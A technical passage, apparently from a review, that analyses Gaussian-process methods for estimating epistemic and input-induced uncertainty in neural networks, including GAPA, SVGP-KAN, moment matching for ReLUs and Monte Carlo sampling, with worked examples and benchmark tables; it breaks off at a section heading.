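In a simple case, the variance levels off quickly as neighbours are added. Suppose the new input and all its neighbours lie one length scale from each other, so that every correlation is 0.61. One neighbour leaves 63% of the original variance, ten leave 43% and 50 leave 40%. An unlimited number would leave 39%, so here there is little reason to use more than 50.

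Bergna and colleagues describe the approximation as conservative, meaning it can't understate epistemic uncertainty relative to the full inducing set. This is correct, but the full set's variance can itself be wrong. If the length scale is too long, both the approximate variance and the full set's variance will be too small.

The lemma also doesn't cover the k-means step, because cluster centres are generally not training points. If two stored points are two length scales apart, conditioning on both leaves 35% of the original variance at a new input halfway between them. If k-means replaces them with a single centre at the midpoint, the variance there falls to almost zero, even though no training input produced that pre-activation. Farthest-first selection avoids this because it picks actual training points.

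A variance can also be too large to be useful. When Bergna and colleagues raised the number of neighbours from 1 to 500 on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the expected calibration error (the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy) fell from about 0.062 to 0.015. More neighbours can only lower the variance, and the mean predictions stayed the same, so the variance from one neighbour was clearly too high. Raising the number of inducing points from 10 to 55,000 also lowered the negative log-likelihood, a score that penalises both errors and misplaced confidence, from 0.248 to 0.117. Nearly all of the gain came between 1,000 and 40,000 points.

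### Layers that learn their functions from outcomes

GAPA places a Gaussian process on a known function φ, whereas other methods place one on an unknown function and learn it from outcomes. In *Activation-Level Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks*, Morales-Álvarez, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2021) trained a network in which every activation function was a one-dimensional Gaussian process. To create a gap in the training data, they sorted each dataset by one input, trained on the outer two thirds and tested on the middle third. On two of the datasets, Energy and Naval, Bayesian neural networks were extremely overconfident in the gap. The network with learned activations had errors of similar size but gave much wider intervals there, so it avoided most of the penalty for overconfidence.

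The SVGP-KAN applies the same idea to a Kolmogorov-Arnold network, in which each connection (edge) between two neurons has its own one-dimensional function and each neuron sums the functions on its incoming edges. *Uncertainty Quantification for Scientific Machine Learning using Sparse Variational Gaussian Process Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Ju, 2025) models each edge function as a Gaussian process with a prior mean of zero. A companion paper, *Scalable and Interpretable Scientific Discovery via Sparse Variational Gaussian Process Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Ju, 2025), treats the edges as independent, so a neuron's variance is the sum of the variances of its incoming edges.

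Each edge has its own inducing points, typically 20 of them. The function's values at these points are unknown, and training fits a Gaussian distribution to them with mean vector μ and covariance matrix S. This is the sparse variational method that Titsias (2009) introduced in *Variational Learning of Inducing Variables in Sparse Gaussian Processes*. The variance of the edge function at x then has two components:

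projected variance = kᵀK⁻¹SK⁻¹k

orthogonal variance = k(x,x) − kᵀK⁻¹k

Here k contains the kernel values between x and the inducing points, and K contains those among the inducing points. The projected variance comes from not knowing the function's values at the inducing points. The orthogonal variance would remain even if those values were known exactly, because the function can still vary between and beyond the inducing points.

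The single training point from the background section makes this concrete. If we put one inducing point at the training point, the best value of S is the posterior variance there, 0.09, and the two components add up to the s²(x) in the earlier table:

| Distance from the inducing point | Projected | Orthogonal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| half a length scale | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
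| one length scale | 0.03 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| two length scales | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| three length scales | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

(Rounding explains the small discrepancy in the third row.)

The projected variance shrinks with distance from the inducing points because the function's values far away have almost no correlation with its values at those points. According to Ju, deep Gaussian-process software that passes means and variances between layers often keeps only this component. The model's variance is then lowest where it has no data. Ju calls this variance collapse and restores the orthogonal component to prevent it.

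For speed, Ju approximates the orthogonal variance. With an amplitude of 1 and an exactly known input, the approximation is 1 minus the sum of the squared kernel values. It correctly approaches 1 far from all inducing points and is exact for a single inducing point, but it subtracts the same information more than once when several inducing points are close together. If x coincides with one inducing point and another lies half a length scale away, the result is 1 − (1 + 0.78) = −0.78, whereas the exact value is 0. Software that uses this formula has to replace negative values with zero or a small number, which makes the variance unreliable near the data.

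The orthogonal variance can also be too large. Training data between two inducing points doesn't reduce it, because the standard method keeps the function's variance given the inducing values at its prior value. *Tighter Sparse Variational Gaussian Processes* relaxes this constraint so that the variance can be smaller at the training points.

### What a small KL weight does

Training an SVGP-KAN means maximising

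expected log-likelihood − λ × KL divergence

The first term measures how well the model fits the outcomes. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the fitted distribution at the inducing points has moved from its prior. Morales-Álvarez and colleagues use λ = 1 and sum the likelihood over all outcomes, which gives the standard approximation to the Bayesian posterior. Ju uses a λ of about 0.01 and describes it as a balance between fitting the data and regularisation.

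If the likelihood is a sum, setting λ to 0.01 has the same effect on the posterior as counting every outcome 100 times. In the single-point example, the best value of S satisfies

1/S = 1/a² + 1/(λσ²)

With a² = 1 and σ² = 0.1, S is 0.09 for λ = 1 but only 0.001 for λ = 0.01. The standard deviation at the training point falls from 0.30 to 0.03, although both values are based on the same single outcome. The orthogonal variance stays the same as long as the kernel and the inducing points are fixed. The total would therefore look normal far from the data, but the estimated uncertainty about the function would be much too low near the data.

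Many programs average the likelihood over the outcomes instead of summing it. With 10,000 outcomes, a weight of 0.01 on the KL term then equals a weight of 100 in the standard formula, and the posterior comes out too wide. Ju's description of the one experiment trained with a likelihood is consistent with either summing or averaging. The other two experiments combine the weight of 0.01 with a mean squared error, which is an average and contains no noise variance. If the squared error in a single layer depends only on the mean predictions, S appears only in the KL term, and training pulls S back to its prior value. Without these details, readers can't tell from the weight of 0.01 whether the reported epistemic variance is too small or too large.

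### Where GAPA fits in this split

GAPA conditions on exact values of φ, so there is no uncertainty about the inducing values. Its epistemic part is therefore all orthogonal variance, apart from a small amount of projected variance that comes from the stabilising term.

An appendix to the GAPA paper derives this connection but contains a misprint. Bergna and colleagues write that the variational covariance, called S above, tends to K as the noise vanishes. In fact it tends to zero. Titsias, in *Variational Model Selection for Sparse Gaussian Process Regression*, an extended version of the 2009 paper, gives the general formula for the best covariance. When the inducing points coincide with the data, it simplifies to

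S = σ²K(K + σ²I)⁻¹

which goes to zero with σ². If S really tended to K, the projected variance would cancel the reduction in the orthogonal variance, and the total would equal the prior variance everywhere, whatever the data. The conclusion of the appendix is nevertheless correct: without noise, the variance is k(z,z) − kᵀK⁻¹k, as GAPA assumes.

### What activation-space variance measures

GAPA's formula calculates how far an input's pre-activations lie from those of the training inputs, in units of ℓ, and uses aᵢ² to convert that distance into a variance. This variance can't describe uncertainty about the activation function, because values such as tanh(0.8) are known exactly. It also isn't a direct estimate of uncertainty about the network's weights, because the method treats them as fixed.

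There is a good argument for treating this distance as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Far from the training inputs, networks that fit the training data equally well can make very different predictions, so any one network's prediction is less trustworthy. The posterior variance of an ordinary Gaussian process with fixed settings also depends only on distances between inputs.

Activation space may also be a better place to measure distance than the raw input space. The network learned its features by training on outcomes, so a change to the input that doesn't matter for the task may barely change them. *Vecchia Gaussian Process Ensembles on Internal Representations of Deep Neural Networks* (Jimenez and Katzfuss, 2025) reviews several methods that estimate uncertainty from distances between features. These methods work well if the features are smooth and remain sensitive to changes in the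 input. In one of the paper's examples, a network misclassified a handwritten 9 as a 5. At one hidden layer, the image was twice as far from its nearest training images as a correctly classified 8 was from its own, and at the next layer it was five times as far.

On the other hand, GAPA's variance can fall when nobody has learned anything. If an engineer adds the pre-activations of an unlabelled input to the store, the variance at that input drops to nearly zero, although its outcome is as unknown as before. The engineer could do this even with the input whose prediction is in doubt. An epistemic part that relevant data could reduce should fall when someone observes an outcome, but GAPA's variance can fall after the engineer runs the network once and stores the pre-activations.

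GAPA also does not account for how informative the outcomes were. In the single-point example, raising the noise variance from 0.1 to 10 raises the true posterior variance at the training point from 0.09 to 0.91, because one very noisy measurement gives little information about the function. GAPA gives almost zero in both cases, since it conditions on noiseless values of φ.

A network can map different inputs to nearly the same features, which is known as feature collapse. Distance in activation space may then fail to distinguish an unfamiliar input from the training data, so the input gets a low variance. The usual remedies constrain the features during training, so they can't be applied to a network that is already frozen.

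Jimenez and Katzfuss address this by fitting a separate Gaussian process from each hidden layer's features to the outcomes and giving less weight to layers whose predictions are uncertain. If a layer has merged inputs with different outcomes, the conflict shows up as noise. On a synthetic dataset whose points separated in the first layer but collided by the last, their method had a mean squared error of 0.018, compared with 0.065 for the network alone. The misread 9 also shows the benefit of using outcomes, since its neighbours were all nines at the earlier layer but a mixture of nines and fives at the later one. GAPA's uncertainty would reflect the distance to these neighbours but not their disagreement, because GAPA doesn't use their labels.

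GAPA's variance is therefore best read as a score for how unfamiliar an input is, in the units of a variance. It is a plausible way to rank inputs by epistemic uncertainty, but there is little reason to trust its absolute size. The benchmark results show much the same pattern.

### Regression results

Bergna and colleagues tested GAPA on three large regression datasets: flight delays (Airline), song release years (Year) and taxi journeys (Taxi). The baselines included an ensemble of separately trained networks and several Laplace approximations, which place a Gaussian distribution over the weights around their trained values. VaLLA is a variational version of the Laplace approximation. The table gives the negative log-likelihood (NLL) and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which extends the average absolute error to predicted distributions. Lower is better for both.

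| Method | Airline NLL | Airline CRPS | Year NLL | Year CRPS | Taxi NLL | Taxi CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 5.121 | 18.695 | 3.673 | 5.023 | 3.775 | 3.755 |
| Ensemble | 5.053 | 18.205 | 3.639 | 4.833 | 3.631 | 3.384 |
| VaLLA 200 | 4.965 | 18.788 | 3.485 | 4.970 | 3.232 | 3.979 |
| GAPA | 4.946 | 18.068 | 3.470 | 4.663 | 3.112 | 4.035 |

GAPA had the best NLL on all three datasets and the best CRPS on Airline and Year. The results are averages over five random seeds, with standard deviations below 0.001. On a third measure, which compares predicted quantiles with observed frequencies, GAPA was best on Year and Taxi and slightly behind VaLLA on Airline.

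On Taxi, GAPA's CRPS was the second worst of eleven methods. Bergna and colleagues call this a small degradation and name another Laplace method, ELLA, as the best, but in their results the ensemble scored better (3.384) than ELLA (3.680). GAPA also scored 7% worse than the original network, whose mean predictions it shares, so its variance must be responsible. NLL penalizes large errors very heavily when the stated variance is small, while CRPS penalizes them less. A variance that is too wide for most journeys but wide enough for the largest errors could therefore improve NLL and worsen CRPS.

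A 2025 comparison by Bergna and colleagues suggests that fitting the variance to outcomes helps. One version took its settings from simple statistics, while the other learned its kernel settings and variational covariance from the outcomes. Their mean predictions were the same, but the learned version had a CRPS of 3.552 on Taxi, compared with 4.01 for the other (lower is better).

All of these regression scores are computed from the total variance. In the 2026 experiments, that total includes the variance predicted by a noise head trained on the outcomes, which can compensate for an epistemic part of the wrong size. The scores are good evidence for GAPA's predictive distributions on these datasets but only weak evidence for its epistemic part.

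### Classification results

The classification experiments use no noise head, so they test the epistemic variance more directly. The network's last layer produces a score (logit) for each class, and GAPA supplies its variance v. Bergna and colleagues divide each score by √(1 + πv/8) before converting the scores to probabilities, so a larger variance makes the prediction less confident. The mean scores are those of the original network. The most probable class could still change if the variances differ a lot between classes, but the reported accuracies were the same as the original network's.

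The main test was whether the uncertainty could identify images from a different dataset. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one. A value of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. For a small network trained on MNIST digits, with Fashion-MNIST clothing images as the unfamiliar data, GAPA reached 0.976 with an uncertainty score designed to isolate the epistemic part, compared with 0.919 for the original network. With the datasets swapped, GAPA reached 0.993 and the original network 0.821.

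Predictions on ordinary MNIST test digits became slightly worse. The NLL rose from 0.068 to 0.073 and the calibration error from 0.005 to 0.016, because the added variance lowered the confidence of predictions that were mostly right. On Fashion-MNIST, the NLL improved from 0.392 to 0.390. The same paper also reports an MNIST NLL of 0.109 for GAPA in a second set of figures. The standard deviations are below 0.001, so random variation between runs can't explain the difference.

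On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, Bergna and colleagues attached GAPA to pretrained image networks called ResNets and used pictures of house numbers as the unfamiliar data. These are the results for the two largest networks:

| Method | ResNet-44 NLL | ResNet-44 AUROC | ResNet-44 test time | ResNet-56 NLL | ResNet-56 AUROC | ResNet-56 test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.275 | 0.885 | 0.8 s | 0.252 | 0.924 | 0.9 s |
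| VaLLA 200 | 0.201 | 0.928 | 273 s | 0.188 | 0.960 | 364 s |
| GAPA | 0.230 | 0.931 | 2.9 s | 0.230 | 0.953 | 3.3 s |

GAPA detected the house numbers about as well as VaLLA in roughly a hundredth of the computing time. On the two smaller networks, it scored somewhat lower than VaLLA (0.907 against 0.940, and 0.926 against 0.933).

GAPA's NLL was less impressive. It improved on the original networks, but six of the eleven baselines did better on ResNet-44 and nine did better on ResNet-56. Detecting unfamiliar images requires only that they get more variance than familiar ones, so the AUROC is weak evidence that the variances are the right size. The NLL does depend on their size, which GAPA sets from simple statistics of the activations.

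### A language model that had probably seen the text

The largest experiment used LLaMA-3.2-3B, a language model with about three billion weights. Bergna and colleagues stored pre-activations from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and then tried to tell new WikiText passages from passages in OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Each passage's epistemic score was the entropy of the averaged next-word prediction minus the average entropy of next-word predictions sampled using GAPA's variances. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is.

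The comparison baseline rescaled all of the model's logits by a single factor. This factor was chosen on the test data to separate the two collections as well as possible, which gave the baseline an unusual advantage. GAPA still beat it once GAPA had about 1,000 inducing points, and 50 neighbours worked better than fewer. A Laplace approximation on the last layer did no better than chance.

Bergna and colleagues point out that OpenWebText is probably familiar to LLaMA itself, whose training data very likely included similar text, and is unfamiliar only relative to the stored WikiText activations. The higher scores on web pages are therefore weak evidence about what LLaMA failed to learn. Storing OpenWebText activations as well would lower GAPA's variance on such pages without changing LLaMA.

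## Estimating the part caused by uncertain inputs

When an input X is uncertain, the exact formula requires the variance of the posterior mean, Var_X[m(X)], which is the input-induced part, and the average posterior variance, E_X[s²(X)], which is the epistemic part. The four common ways to obtain these two quantities range from a single multiplication to thousands of random draws. Throughout, X has mean μ and variance v.

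### Squared slope times input variance

The cheapest method replaces the posterior mean with its tangent line at μ:

m(X) ≈ m(μ) + m′(μ)(X − μ)

Only X varies on the right-hand side, so the input-induced part is

Var_X[m(X)] ≈ m′(μ)² v

With several inputs, the formula becomes gᵀΣg, where g is the vector of slopes and Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. In GAPA, each neuron's posterior mean is its activation function φ, which depends only on that neuron's own pre-activation, so the single-input formula still applies. Bergna and colleagues multiply the squared slope of φ by the variance of that pre-activation.

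The method needs one derivative and works for any input distribution with a known mean and variance. It assumes that the function is nearly straight over the range of likely inputs. This assumption fails at the minimum of f(x) = x², where the slope is zero and the first-order variance is therefore zero for any input variance. If X is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the true variance of X² is 2, and its true mean is 1, while the first-order estimate of the mean is 0. The approximation is much better further up the curve. At μ = 3, with the same input variance, it gives a variance of 36, and the exact value is 38. The failure matters in engineering because people often run machines at the setting that maximises or minimises some quantity. The slope is zero there, so a first-order calculation always makes small errors in the setting look harmless.

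The approximation can also greatly overestimate the variance. Kuang and Lin (2026), in *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks*, give the example of sin(X), where X is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance v. The slope at 0 is 1, so the first-order variance is v, which can grow without limit. The true variance is bounded because sine stays between −1 and 1. It equals (1 − e^(−2v))/2, which never exceeds 0.5.

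### The noisy-input Gaussian process

GAPA takes its input term from *Gaussian Process Training with Input Noise* (McHutchon and Rasmussen, 2011). The paper's noisy-input Gaussian process (NIGP) solves a harder problem than a single uncertain test input, because the training inputs are noisy too. The derivation has four steps.

1. The recorded input x is the true input plus an error ε_x with variance v, and the outcome is the function at the true input plus an error ε_y with variance σ². Hence y = f(x − ε_x) + ε_y.
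2. A first-order expansion around the recorded input gives y ≈ f(x) − ε_x f′(x) + ε_y. This step ignores the curvature of f.
3. The slope f′(x) is unknown, since f is. The derivative of a Gaussian process is another Gaussian process, so the slope has a mean and a variance of its own. McHutchon and Rasmussen keep only the mean, m′(x). This step ignores uncertainty about the slope.
4. The two remaining errors are independent, so their variances add. The outcome is now f(x) plus noise with variance σ² + m′(x)² v.

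The result is an ordinary Gaussian process with exact inputs and a noise level that rises where the function is steep. In the formulas for the posterior mean and variance, σ² for training point i becomes σ² + m′(xᵢ)² v, which gives points on steep stretches less weight. At a new noisy input, the predictive variance is

s²(x) + m′(x)² v + σ²

and the three terms are the epistemic, input-induced and aleatoric parts.

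McHutchon and Rasmussen could have kept the uncertainty about the slope, since the mean and variance of the outcome still have exact formulas when it is included. They report that the calculation required a lot of computation and that earlier experiments showed no significant improvement. This is reassuring for datasets with enough points to determine the slope, but less so for sparse regions, where plausible functions may rise or fall steeply even though their average is flat.

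Training is circular because the slopes and the noise levels depend on each other. The method first fits a standard Gaussian process, ignoring input noise, and computes its slope at every training point. It then adds the extra noise and adjusts all the settings, including v, to maximise the marginal likelihood. Repeating the procedure with the new slopes can improve the fit.

The main illustration is a near-square wave, with flat tops and bottoms joined by steep edges. McHutchon and Rasmussen generated 60 points with noise of standard deviation 0.05 in the outputs and 0.3 in the inputs. They compared NIGP with a standard Gaussian process and with a method by Kersting and colleagues that learns a varying noise level from the scatter of the training points. They scored each method on 1,000 new noisy measurements.

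| Method | Estimated output noise | Estimated input noise | Log probability per test point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Gaussian process | 0.16 | none | 0.419 |
| Kersting and colleagues | varies with the input | none | 0.740 |
| NIGP | 0.052 | 0.305 | 0.885 |
| True value | 0.050 | 0.300 | |

The standard Gaussian process has only one noise level for the whole curve. Large errors near the edges raised it to three times the true value, so its error bars were much too wide on the flat stretches. The difference of 0.466 in log probability means NIGP gave a typical test outcome about 1.6 times as much probability density. The method of Kersting and colleagues also widened its error bars near most edges, but at two of them the training points happened to have small errors, so its variance there was too small. NIGP avoided this because its extra variance comes from the slope of the fitted curve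 instead of the local scatter.

This success seems to conflict with the results of Martin and Elster, whose estimates of input noise often shrank to zero. The shape of the function explains at least part of the difference. Input errors have no effect on the flat stretches of a square wave, so the scatter there can be used to estimate the output noise, and the extra scatter near the edges can be used to estimate the input noise. On a straight line, every point has the same total noise, σ² + m′² v, and no amount of data can show how much of it comes from each source. McHutchon and Rasmussen note that their model is essentially a standard Gaussian process in that case.

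They also tested six functions with 25 training points each, over a range of input noise levels and 20 random seeds. NIGP beat the standard Gaussian process on all six whenever there was input noise, and nearly always beat the method of Kersting and colleagues. All six functions had varying slopes, which NIGP needs.

In the same experiments, McHutchon and Rasmussen compared two ways of predicting at a noisy test point. The first used the first-order formula. The second treated the test input as Gaussian, with the input variance learned in training, and computed the exact mean and variance of the function over that distribution. The second was slower but generally gave better predictions, though it is more vulnerable to a badly wrong estimate of v.

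### Adding the curvature of the posterior variance

The first-order formula leaves the epistemic part at s²(μ), its value at the mean input. Girard and colleagues corrected this by expanding s²(X) around μ to second order. The linear term averages to zero, because X is as likely to lie above μ as below it, and the average of (X − μ)² is v. The full variance of the function is then

Var[f(X)] ≈ s²(μ) + ½ (s²)″(μ) v + m′(μ)² v

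where (s²)″ is the second derivative, or curvature, of the posterior variance. The first two terms form the epistemic part.

Differentiating the variance of f(x) twice shows what the new term contains:

½ (s²)″ = Var(f′) + Cov(f, f″)

The first piece, which can't be negative, is the uncertainty about the slope that NIGP drops in its third step. The second piece is the covariance between the function's value and its curvature. In the earlier example of a straight line with an uncertain slope, the curvature f″ is zero, and the new term equals the interaction term of 0.2 that the first-order method missed.

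With a squared exponential kernel, the covariance piece is usually negative, because functions that are high at a point tend to bend down on either side. Close to the data, the slope piece is larger and the whole term is positive. The posterior variance rises in either direction from a training point, so an uncertain input there adds to the epistemic part. Further out, s² levels off towards the prior variance and its curvature turns negative. For the single training point from the background section, the curvature changes sign 0.71 length scales away.

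A negative term means that input noise can lower the variance of the prediction. Suppose the mean input is one length scale from the training point and the input has a standard deviation of half a length scale. The posterior variance at the mean input is 0.67. The true input might lie further from the training point, where the variance is somewhat higher, or closer, where it is much lower, so the average over all possible inputs is only 0.62. If the observed outcome was zero, the posterior mean is zero everywhere and there is no input-induced part to offset this drop, so the total variance falls too.

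Ustyuzhaninov, Kazlauskaite and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional uncertainty in deep Gaussian processes*, constructed the same kind of example, with one inducing point whose value is zero and a mean input far from it. Their version of the expansion lacks the factor of one half, which doubles the curvature term but doesn't change its sign. They also examined better-covered inputs by spacing inducing points evenly up to three length scales either side of the mean, and found that the most negative curvature in that region approached zero as they added points. A fall in variance therefore mainly indicates that the layer is receiving inputs outside the region its data cover.

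Girard and colleagues tested the expansion on simulated measurements from a chemical process that neutralises acid. Their Gaussian process had 1,228 training examples and predicted the pH ten steps ahead, feeding each prediction back as an input. With the expansion's rough estimate of the input-induced part, the average negative log density of the true outcomes was 0.62 (lower is better). When they treated each fed-back prediction as exact, it was 1,980, because the predicted variances were so small that the true values lay many standard deviations from the predictions.

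The expansion is reliable only if the input's standard deviation is small compared with the length scale. When the mean input is at the training point and the input variance is twice the squared length scale, the expansion gives an epistemic part of 1.91, nearly twice the prior variance of 1. When the mean input is one length scale away from the training point and the observed outcome is zero, the same input variance gives a slightly negative total, which is impossible for a variance. The expansion also does not correct the error in the x² example. That function is known exactly, so s² and its curvature are both zero, and the missing variance comes from the curvature of the mean.

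### Exact moment matching

For a squared exponential kernel and a Gaussian input, neither average needs an approximation. Quiñonero-Candela, Girard and Rasmussen (2003), in *Prediction at an Uncertain Input for Gaussian Processes and Relevance Vector Machines*, give the full derivation. The posterior mean is a weighted sum of kernel values, m(x) = Σⱼ βⱼ k(x,xⱼ), with weights β = (K + σ²I)⁻¹y. Averaging it over X therefore only requires the average of each kernel value. As a function of x, the kernel has the shape of a Gaussian curve, and so does the density of X. The integral of a product of two Gaussian curves has a closed form:

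qⱼ = E_X[k(X,xⱼ)] = a² √(ℓ²/(ℓ² + v)) exp(−(μ − xⱼ)² / 2(ℓ² + v))

This is another squared exponential curve with a longer length scale, √(ℓ² + v), and a lower peak. Input uncertainty therefore makes the average prediction a smoother function of μ.

The variance also needs the average product of two kernel values:

Lᵢⱼ = E_X[k(X,xᵢ) k(X,xⱼ)] = a⁴ √(ℓ²/(ℓ² + 2v)) exp(−(μ − cᵢⱼ)²/(ℓ² + 2v)) exp(−(xᵢ − xⱼ)²/4ℓ²)

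where cᵢⱼ is the midpoint between xᵢ and xⱼ. The two parts are then

epistemic = a² − Σᵢⱼ [(K + σ²I)⁻¹]ᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ

input-induced = Σᵢⱼ βᵢβⱼLᵢⱼ − (Σⱼ βⱼqⱼ)²

The earlier example had a single training point, and the input was centred on it with a standard deviation of half a length scale. So each sum has one term, with q = 0.894 and L = 0.816. The formulas again give 1 − 0.816/1.1 = 0.26 for the epistemic part and 1.091² × (0.816 − 0.894²) = 0.02 for the input-induced part. The mean prediction falls from 1.09 to 0.98 because the posterior mean peaks at the training point and the true input probably lies to one side of it.

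The next table compares the three methods on this example at several distances, all with the same input variance. The values are variances of the function and exclude the noise.

| Distance of the mean input from the training point | Input known exactly | First-order | With the curvature term | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| one length scale | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
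| two length scales | 0.98 | 1.01 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The first-order method performs worst at the training point, where it underestimates the variance by about two thirds. Two length scales away, its estimate of the total variance exceeds the prior variance of 1, while the exact total is 0.977, slightly below the 0.983 for a known input.

Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen (2015), in *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control*, describe PILCO, a method that learns to control robots from very few trials. PILCO plans by chaining many one-step predictions, so almost every input is uncertain. It can handle this uncertainty either by moment matching or by linearising the posterior mean. They warn that linearisation can make the predicted distributions too narrow, and give an example.

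Ju uses the formula for qⱼ in the SVGP-KAN and describes the longer length scale as a safeguard against overconfident extrapolation. The table supports this only in part, since input uncertainty slightly lowered the variance two length scales from the data. Ju's fast approximation to the orthogonal variance is also inaccurate when inputs are uncertain, because it squares the average kernel value instead of averaging the squared kernel value, which is larger. With one inducing point and the mean input directly on it, the approximation gives 0.20 and the exact value is 0.18. When the input variance rises to one squared length scale, the values are 0.50 and 0.42.

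Closed forms may not exist for other kernels or input distributions. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues also point out that only the mean and variance are exact, not the Gaussian shape.

### A ReLU with an uncertain input

Moment matching works for some fixed activation functions as well. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), a very common choice, returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks* (2024) gives the exact mean and variance for a Gaussian input and credits them to work by Frey and Hinton from 1999. Write r = μ/√v, and let Φ be the probability that a standard Gaussian variable lies below a given value and p its density. Then

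mean = μ Φ(r) + √v p(r)

variance = (μ² + v) Φ(r) + μ√v p(r) − mean²

The first-order method uses the slope of the ReLU, which is 0 for a negative mean input and 1 for a positive one. With an input variance of 1, the results are:

| Mean input | ReLU at the mean input | Exact mean output | First-order variance | Exact variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0.008 | 0 | 0.006 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.198 | 0 | 0.171 |
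| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.698 | 1.00 | 0.553 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.008 | 1.00 | 0.960 |

At a mean input of −0.5, the first-order method gives zero variance, even though the true input is positive 31% of the time and the neuron then has a positive output. At +0.5 it gives nearly twice the correct variance, because it doesn't account for the 31% of inputs that the ReLU sets to zero. As the mean input crosses zero, the first-order variance jumps from 0 to 1, while the exact variance rises smoothly. *Favour* (2023) notes that the first-order rule differs from the Gaussian calculation but suggests that setting so many variances to zero may have a useful regularising effect. That might help a network train, but it doesn't make the variance of an individual neuron more reliable.

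The exact mean output is also higher than the ReLU's output at the mean input, by 0.198 in both middle rows. A mean-preserving layer such as GAPA leaves out this shift and passes on the original network's values, 0 and 0.5. If the network has to keep these values as its predictions, the relevant measure of error is the average squared distance from them, which equals the variance plus the squared shift. At −0.5 this is 0.171 + 0.039 = 0.210, and at +0.5 it is 0.592. A layer could report these numbers without changing any prediction.

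Petersen, Mishra and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification via Stable Distribution Propagation*, defend linearisation, including its unshifted mean. They argue that moment matching gives poor predictions in pretrained networks because it shifts the means away from the values for which training adjusted the later layers. They also prove that, for one ReLU with a Gaussian input, linearisation gives the best Gaussian approximation in total variation distance, which measures how much probability two distributions place differently. For an input with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, the linearised distribution matches the true one exactly at all positive outputs, but it spreads the 31% of probability that belongs at zero over negative values.

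Total variation distance doesn't depend on how far the misplaced probability lies from its correct position, but the variance depends heavily on it. The theorem can therefore hold even when the variance is 81% too high, and that error matters more than the total variation distance when splitting a total variance into parts. The argument about pretrained networks is stronger, but it concerns the mean passed to the next layer, so one can still use the exact variance around the original prediction.

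Kuang and Lin reached a different conclusion from Petersen and colleagues, partly because they used a different measure. They derived exact means and covariances for ReLU, sine and several other activation functions. On random networks with large input variances, their method's KL divergence was tens to thousands of times lower than that of common alternatives. They measured this divergence against a Gaussian with the true mean and covariance, which favours methods that compute those two quantities accurately. They also proved that, for smooth activation functions, making the input's standard deviation ten times smaller reduces the error of moment matching about 10,000-fold but that of linearisation generally only about 100-fold, because linearisation misses the shift in the mean.

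A Gaussian can match the mean and variance of a ReLU's output exactly and still be a poor approximation of its distribution. At a mean input of −0.5, the output is exactly zero 69% of the time and never negative, but the matching Gaussian places about 32% of its probability below zero.

### Monte Carlo sampling

Monte Carlo sampling replaces the integrals with averages over random draws. The method draws T inputs x₁, …, x_T from the distribution of X and calculates m and s² at each. The average of s² estimates the epistemic part, and the variance of m estimates the input-induced part. This works for any kernel, activation function or input distribution, and it keeps the shape of the output distribution as well as its variance.

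The disadvantage is that accurate estimates need many draws. The error is proportional to 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many draws. If m(X) is roughly Gaussian, 200 draws estimate its variance to within about 10%, and reaching 1% takes 20,000. Thompson and McCrory (2026), in *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons*, measured this for a network with one hidden layer of 12 ReLU neurons that predicts the condition of lithium-ion batteries. They derived exact formulas for the mean and variance of its output. Over 40 test batteries, raising the number of draws from 1,000 to a million reduced the typical error in the mean by a factor of 32 and in the variance by a factor of 31, close to the 31.6 that the square-root rule predicts.

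Random draws can also miss rare but important inputs. If a function jumps sharply in a region that contains one input in a thousand, 100 draws will miss the region about 90% of the time, and the miss cannot be detected from the estimated variance. Petersen and colleagues add that covariance estimates become less accurate when inputs have many dimensions, as images do.

Evaluating the function at a few points chosen in advance takes less computation but can miss variation between them. The unscented method, for example, uses the mean and a point a fixed distance on either side. Kuang and Lin give the example of a sine wave that crosses zero at all three points, so the method gives a variance of zero although the output varies between −1 and 1.

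Girard and colleagues compared the expansion, exact moment matching and sampling on the Mackey-Glass series, a standard test for forecasting chaotic systems. They trained a Gaussian process on 100 points and forecast 100 steps ahead, carrying the uncertainty forward at every step.

| Method | Average squared error | Average negative log density |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion with the curvature term | 0.461 | 1.130 |
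| Exact moment matching | 0.340 | 0.847 |
| Sampling | 0.377 | 0.898 |

Lower is better in both columns. The expansion did worst, probably because the inputs become very uncertain over 100 steps and the expansion only describes the function close to the mean input. Moment matching did slightly better than sampling, even though it treats every intermediate distribution as Gaussian. Sampling used only 50 draws, so random error may well explain the difference.

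Sampling can also handle noise in the training inputs. Lee, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Network Gaussian Process Considering Input Uncertainty for Composite Structures Assembly*, studied actuators that push aircraft parts into shape with slightly inaccurate forces. They added random errors to each pair of inputs and averaged the kernel over the draws. The averaged kernel replaces the original one in the usual formulas, and the method works for any error distribution. They recommend drawing samples until the largest coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) is below 2.5%.

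### Choosing a method

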